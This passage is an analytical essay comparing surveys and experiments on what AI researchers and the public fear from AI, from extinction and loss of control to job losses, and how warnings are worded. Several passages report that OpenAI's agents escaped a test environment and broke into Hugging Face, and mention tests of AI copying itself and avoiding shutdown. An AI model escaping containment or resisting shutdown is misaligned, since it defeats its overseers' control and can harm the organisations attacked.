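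Lena might still be inconsistent. If her 5 percent referred only to extinction, the expected loss would be about 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, far worse than a disrupted election. Someone who ranked dangers by expected harm would put extinction first. But the London team asked what worried her, and people tend to worry about what is close and familiar. She may also feel responsible for deepfakes and know how to detect them, while her 5 percent is a guess she would not defend for long.

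If the two samples held similar views, many researchers must be like Lena. Out of every hundred, about 47 would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, but at most eight or nine would name anything in that area as their main worry. At least 38 would therefore see a substantial danger but name something else as their main worry. Voters in The Argument's poll did much the same, and since researchers do it too, ignorance of the subject probably isn't the explanation.

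The pattern also appears within the AI Impacts survey. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's King Midas problem. Of these, 54 percent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

### Two disputed methods

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take AI Impacts' survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which some researchers do not believe. Under that assumption, he argued, almost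 any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

His objection to the assumption is fair, but it applies to the question that produced the lowest share, 38 percent. The three questions that produced 41 to 51 percent do not include the assumption, so it is unlikely to explain why so many researchers gave high numbers. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Respondents who had worked through the possible causes should not have given a higher number when asked about only one of them.

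In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace mostly defends the survey against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and the group paid respondents to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. Some critics also suspected that funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with existential risk, had influenced the questions. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder.

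Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 percent on extinction or disempowerment. The overall median therefore can't be the result of activists answering in large numbers. But if people who have thought little about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may be what people write when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

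Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could be because the argument persuades people who study it, or because people who are already worried study it more. Grace claims only that the numbers are rough and that they refute the old assurance that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the survey is convincing on that narrower claim.

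The London survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey, in which 15 percent of those invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started, and the responses they analysed came from 4.3 percent of the people they invited. They did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts criticises them for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. They say that they required respondents to have ticked a consent box.

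They also sampled a different population, which included scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English. Responses may also have changed since 2024, when researchers gave answers such as "misinformation". The survey ran nearly two years before the paper appeared in March 2026, and two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

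A question that asks for a single worry has its own bias, because it doesn't measure how much people fear the second item on their list. If every researcher were very afraid of losing control of AI but slightly more afraid of criminals, existential risk would score zero. The answers are good evidence of which worry researchers would raise first, but they don't reliably show how dangerous researchers think AI is.

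### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5 to 10 percent.

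Opinion moved much less than the change in the median suggests. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. When the three versions of the question are pooled, 51 percent of respondents to the later survey gave an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with a little under 47 percent in 2023. The later survey also had a lower response rate, about 10 percent, so some of the change could come from who replied.

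Researchers' views on what deserved concern also changed little. False information still came first, at 83 percent, while the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals stood at 46 and 43 percent. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 percent chose faster progress and 34 percent chose slower. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

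### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of a question has an even larger effect on what researchers predict about work. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116.

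The forecasts for these two events were 69 years apart, though the events ought to be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap had also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and Portfolio reports a 56-year gap in the latest survey, between 2042 and 2098.

Both AI Impacts questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither was about how long it would take to put a technology to use. Some readers still explain the gap by that delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, describes the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

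Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. They note that people asked about occupations had to begin by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and by naming a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a midwife may well find 2047 absurdly early. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but few people can have expected a disruption long enough to explain a gap of seven decades.

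Forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave a year for a stated probability or a probability for a stated year. For the question about tasks, the first group's forecasts reached 50 percent in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

A journalist could therefore report either that researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything within a generation or that they expect some jobs to be safe into the next century. A clerk can't learn from either date when she might lose her job, because that depends on when employers adopt the machines, and both questions excluded adoption.

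### Researchers beside the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides the best direct comparison because both groups answered the same questions. Its 1,013 experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at recent AI conferences. In 2024, 64 percent of the public but only 39 percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. The gap in concern was larger, with more than half the public extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with a quarter of the experts.

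The public generally expects AI to make less progress than experts do, which counts against the idea that experts worry less because they know how limited AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys both groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than this panel in 71 percent of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent.

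So the public expects AI to be less capable than experts do, but to destroy more jobs. The two groups probably disagree less about what AI can do than about who will benefit. Portfolio also reports from Pew's survey that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. People who build AI have good reason to expect a share of the gains. But not all of them are confident about jobs. In the London survey, researchers in companies were slightly more likely than those elsewhere to name jobs as their main worry.

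In Pew's survey, the public and the experts were almost equally likely to want more control over how AI was used in their own lives (about 55 percent and 57 percent). That wish is close to Pettit's concern about other people's power over one's choices, since the power in question belongs mostly to the companies and agencies that use AI. The question did not measure fear that AI systems will escape everyone's control, so it can't show which group fears that more.

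O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement when they compared researchers' answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups picked the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 28 percent of the public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 9 percent of researchers.

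Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public. This may be why researchers can sound alarmed in one survey and optimistic in another.

AI researchers do not always recognise how many concerns they share with the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, although some of these respondents must also have given extinction a 10 percent chance.

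### Why experts disagree with each other

"Expert" can mean almost anyone who has published on AI, or someone chosen for a record of accurate predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports on a panel of more than 270 international experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a questionnaire that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to researchers in the Nordic countries.

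| Survey | Who counted as an expert | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors in six leading AI conferences and journals | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Specialists in AI | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
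| MIT AI Risk Initiative, as reported by NDTV | More than 270 international AI experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, as reported by Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

The MIT figure describes by far the mildest event, although it looks the most alarming of the medians and averages. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so someone could accept the panel's 10 percent and still think extinction practically impossible.

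Survey results also depend on who agrees to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the first AI Impacts question from people attending an event at Harvard University. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are also unlikely to be typical. In the Swedish survey, the highest answers, 60 to 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at one university. Other respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others said nobody knew enough to give a number.

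Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people could control and those who saw it as an agent that people could not. This division corresponds closely to the two fears. People who think of AI as a tool will worry about the people who use it, such as employers or criminals, and only those who think of it as an agent have much reason to fear domination by AI itself.

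Field also found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the general name for the reasoning behind Russell's coffee machine. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the argument, but people also tend not to read about subjects they find silly. The pattern was similar in the London survey, where 5 percent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the rest.

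Researchers who take runaway AI seriously often also fear the people in charge of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to which Field contributed, reports interviews with 25 researchers. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, since AI that improved AI could set off the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. But the interviewees most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves.

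Even after the incidents of 2026, what AI researchers worry about most still seems to differ from what they think possible. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years. But most thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society. The poll is too small to show whether opinion had changed since 2024.

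The Forecasting Research Institute found that discussion did little to narrow experts' disagreement about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, mostly AI specialists on the worried side and superforecasters on the sceptical side. After weeks of debate, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

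The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. Their forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics then put the risk at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong.

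## Does the wording of a warning change what people fear or do?

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by distracting people from problems AI is already causing. In June 2023, soon after the heads of leading AI companies signed their statement on extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from the House of Lords, which called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

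Critics usually count job losses among the present harms, so their claim implies that fear of domination makes people less afraid of unemployment. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen people different warnings and comparing their answers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the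 style of the New York Times, so that the groups would respond to differences in content rather than style.

In the first experiment, participants rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined several judgements, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third they asked all of these questions.

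The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point, a modest but not trivial effect for five headlines.

If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of the immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised those ratings by 0.18 points on the capability question. The critics' strongest support came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which made some chance differences likely, and after they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment,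 the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. A photo caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarizes this as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". That is plausible, but Hoes and Gilardi report effects for immediate harms as a group, not for job losses alone. A headline about extinction could therefore have made people worry less about jobs and more about bias without changing the reported effect.

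The experiments are good evidence that people can take in a warning about extinction without becoming less worried about other dangers. They don't test whether such warnings divert governments, newspapers and charitable funders from those dangers. A parliamentary committee, for example, has limited time, and the hours it spends on extinction can't also be spent on redundancy pay. Officials can address both kinds of danger in one document, as President Biden did in his executive order on AI, signed five months after the statement on extinction. It covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as catastrophic misuse. To find out whether attention to one kind of danger reduces attention to the other, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and grants over several years. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, which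 is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but they do not report the results in their article.

### Describing AI in human terms

Critics also complain that warnings describe AI as if it were a person. A system that "wants" and "decides" sounds more like a potential master than one that produces outputs does, so one might expect this language to increase the fear of domination in particular.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered one survey before and another after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. Half of them read versions that described the systems in human terms. According to one such passage, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do",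 while the plainer version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 718 in these groups.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect on twelve of their thirteen measures, including fear of losing control of AI and expectations about machines replacing workers. The thirteenth was inconclusive. They point out that a single session can't rule out a gradual effect from reading such language for years.

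A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" texts. These readers did come to think worse of AI's effect on society and to have less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues weighed the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the answers fit a real change in views with how well they fit no change. For AI's effect on society, the answers were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed. For the replacement of workers, they were seven times as likely if views had not changed, and for loss of control the evidence did not clearly favour either conclusion.

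Articles about catastrophe had no clear effect on the fear of losing control, which is odd. The group may have been too small to show one. The survey also used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, and an increase in fear could have been hidden if people found the later statements harder to agree with. The same problem makes the fall in confidence about testing less certain. The results on society and work are firmer because participants answered the same questions both times. But the questions about work were mostly about whether AI would match or replace doctors and teachers, and people can expect that without fearing for their own income.

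This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found. A text about catastrophe can make people gloomier about AI in general without changing how they expect it to affect work.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warning people would act on, which neither of the experiments above had tested. They conducted their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, on behalf of the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public about the risks of AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans a selection from 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

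The survey used best-worst choice. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and respondents picked the ones that would do most and least to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each respondent saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times.

In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. If respondents picked the message as best in 1,200 of those 3,500 appearances and as worst in 500, its net score would be 700, or a fifth of its appearances. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero. The advantage over an ordinary rating scale is that respondents can't call everything important, as most people did when AP-NORC asked them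 about both human control and protecting workers.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score and messages about existential risk the lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups of respondents, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied the least of any theme.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them works. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must balance out and some theme must come last, even if all 18 messages made people keener to act. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings about existential risk "fail to mobilize concern or action", but their data don't support a claim that strong. To test it, they would have needed to compare people who had read such a warning with people who had read nothing, and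 to offer both groups a real petition.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero. Different lines about extinction might also have done better, but they probably would not have scored higher than the ones about jobs, because the extinction theme did poorly across so many groups.

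A campaign group has an interest in finding a message that works, and the paper uses the test to support a strategy it has already argued for. But Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope for the opposite result. The survey's date matters more, because it took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when a warning about uncontrolled AI still had to rely mostly on predictions.

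### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations for why extinction is a weak message. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing beliefs. If so, a slogan like "everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then lose it. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI.

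Trippenbach and colleagues' own results fit the theory rather badly. Weapons of mass destruction can also kill everyone the reader knows, yet messages about them scored better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did well even though they reminded people of death, as focus group participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. A footnote addresses a similar objection about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people in 1983 remembered the Second World War and could relate nuclear war to their own lives. But those memories should also have made death more vivid, which, according to the theory, would have made the film easier to dismiss.

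*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, by a volunteer who canvassed for candidates in the 2026 Democratic primaries, reports that voters had become willing to discuss existential risk from AI within the previous six months. A canvasser who cares about the subject may mistake politeness for interest, and some voters who agree to talk about "AI risk" are probably thinking of their jobs. Still, a volunteer should have noticed if the subject repelled most people.

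The second explanation is that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own experience. This accounts for the success of messages about jobs and children, but a personal stake can't fully explain it. The strongest response to both themes came from people aged 65 and over, few of whom have a job to lose, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. It may be enough to picture someone AI would harm, such as a grandchild looking for a first job. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point when they cite the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example.

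Another of their explanations is that people underestimate growth by repeated doubling. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three, and few people would guess the second figure. This tendency may well make forecasts of very rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. It is less relevant to a short message that doesn't mention growth.

### Who is to blame for lost jobs?

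The success of messages about jobs conflicts with what Seismic heard in its focus groups. Participants cared deeply about work, but they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Survey respondents may have picked the messages about jobs because those worried them most, without intending to write to a politician.

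The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found a similar result in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They gave workers forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Workers who read the earlier dates worried slightly more, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly.

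A date defines a problem, in Entman's terms, but leaves out the cause, the moral judgement and the remedy, so readers have nobody to blame and nothing to demand. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, tested much angrier language on voters and reported the results in *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*. The two statements with the highest net agreement included claims that AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. By contrast, voters split almost evenly, 32 percent to 31, on a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI might be the best thing civilisation had ever created.

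The popular wording combines the two fears. The working man loses his worth, which sounds like displacement, and his liberty, which sounds like domination, though by rich people rather than machines. That may be why it appeals to people who would be indifferent to a forecast. But the test measured agreement, not persuasion, so many voters may have already held this opinion. The statement also makes several claims, and anyone who agreed with it may have had only one of them in mind.

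Politicians can make the missing connection between workers' worries and a policy. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaced large numbers of jobs. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that he said voters' main concern about AI was whether it would devastate their own or their children's economic future, and that his party had no policy to address this. People who see retraining as their own responsibility might think differently once a candidate offers them a policy to vote for, though no experiment has yet tested this.

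### A break-in instead of a prediction

If people respond to examples they can picture, the events of July 2026 should have made warnings about loss of control more effective. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script to show which lines they like and dislike.

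In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect, and that dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

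Engagious has published no figures from this test, not even the number of participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It added an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the complaint that it is dehumanising. Either change could have won people over. Participants in August had also been exposed to two more weeks of news about AI, even if few of them had followed the break-in.

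Engagious recommends that a warning begin with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then tell the Hugging Face story, and then turn to future catastrophes and the rules that might prevent them. It did not report testing the same material in a different order, so the advice to start with jobs is still a hypothesis. The advice suggests that fear of unemployment could get people to listen to a warning about control, a use that the critics of extinction talk did not consider.

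Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. People may therefore not need to be persuaded to fear domination before they approve of rules against it, but that fear could still affect how much they are willing to give up for those rules.

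### An evening at Harvard

The full argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction might have more effect than a short headline or focus group script. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard University event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of its authors, spoke for 13 minutes. He then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised common objections, and took questions from the audience.

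In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. They could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range.

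Most people didn't change their answer, even though the median rose by 20 points. Twenty-nine moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The average estimate rose by only about six points, to 56.9 percent. The median rose more because it could only move in whole ranges, and a few people were enough to move it into a higher one.

People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers' initial estimates were no lower than anyone else's, so they were not simply coming into line with the rest. Perhaps the argument is most persuasive on first hearing, or perhaps people who already knew it had made up their minds.

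The audience had chosen to come, and half did not complete both surveys, so the results are hard to apply to people who did not attend. Some may have felt they should report more concern after listening to a speaker who was also running the surveys, even though their answers were anonymous. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

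The Argument's poll suggested that a higher estimate of the risk does not necessarily lead to action. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent because it had little room to rise, and the survey did not ask what people planned to do.

### Do gorillas persuade anyone?

Hardly anyone has tested whether the comparison with other species persuades people, but an early experiment gives some reason to expect little from any particular argument. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) compared several essays that emphasised different points about the danger of AI, and found little evidence that any of them persuaded readers better than the rest.

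AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, included the comparison in a small poll of the American public, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate. The comparison appeared under the name "second species". A longer version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an illustration of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice, captioned with the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

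The second-species argument raised estimates less than arguments that human affairs could get out of hand, for example because events move too fast. But no argument had a large effect. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

The poll also included the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as a dummy argument that AI might threaten humanity. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk, so these ratings are probably a poor measure of persuasion. An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all at raising estimates, which fits the failure of Musk, Altman and Amodei to convince conservatives. One reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring,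 because those cited in the appeal put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, while the average participant had started at 24 percent.

AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and with about 45 people per argument, the main round could not have detected subtle effects. An earlier round listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of its 40 participants lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The species comparison has several well-known counterarguments, so it could have a very different effect in a debate than when read alone. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more worried on average, but Soares was able to answer them.

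No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of different animal analogies in warnings about AI, or tested whether horse analogies make people more afraid for their jobs. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read one of six texts of equal length. Five would argue that people may come to depend on more capable AI, four of them using an animal (a gorilla, a chicken, an ant or a well-kept dog) and one using none. The sixth would be about AI and music. Comparing the gorilla text with the text without an animal would show the effect of the gorilla analogy, and comparing the text without an animal with the music text would show the effect of the argument.

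Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between a text that leads 35 percent of readers to see a high risk and one that leads 40 percent to do so. With 45 in each group, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points. Six groups of 1,500 would total 9,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Two more groups could read about unemployment, one in a text that mentions horses and the other in a text that doesn't.

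The survey should ask separately about dying, losing a say in the future and losing work, since most questions in earlier studies combined the first two. The text about the ant might make people fear death, while the one about the dog describes a comfortable life in which an owner makes the decisions. If the text about the dog made readers more afraid of losing their say but no more afraid of dying, that would be good evidence that people fear domination in Pettit's sense. If only the texts about the ant and the chicken had any effect, it would seem that people mainly fear harm and that many would accept a kind master.

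To measure action, researchers could give each participant an extra dollar and let them keep it, donate it to a campaign for rules on shutting down AI systems, or donate it to one for income support. They could repeat the same questions a month later, when most people would have forgotten which animal they had read about.
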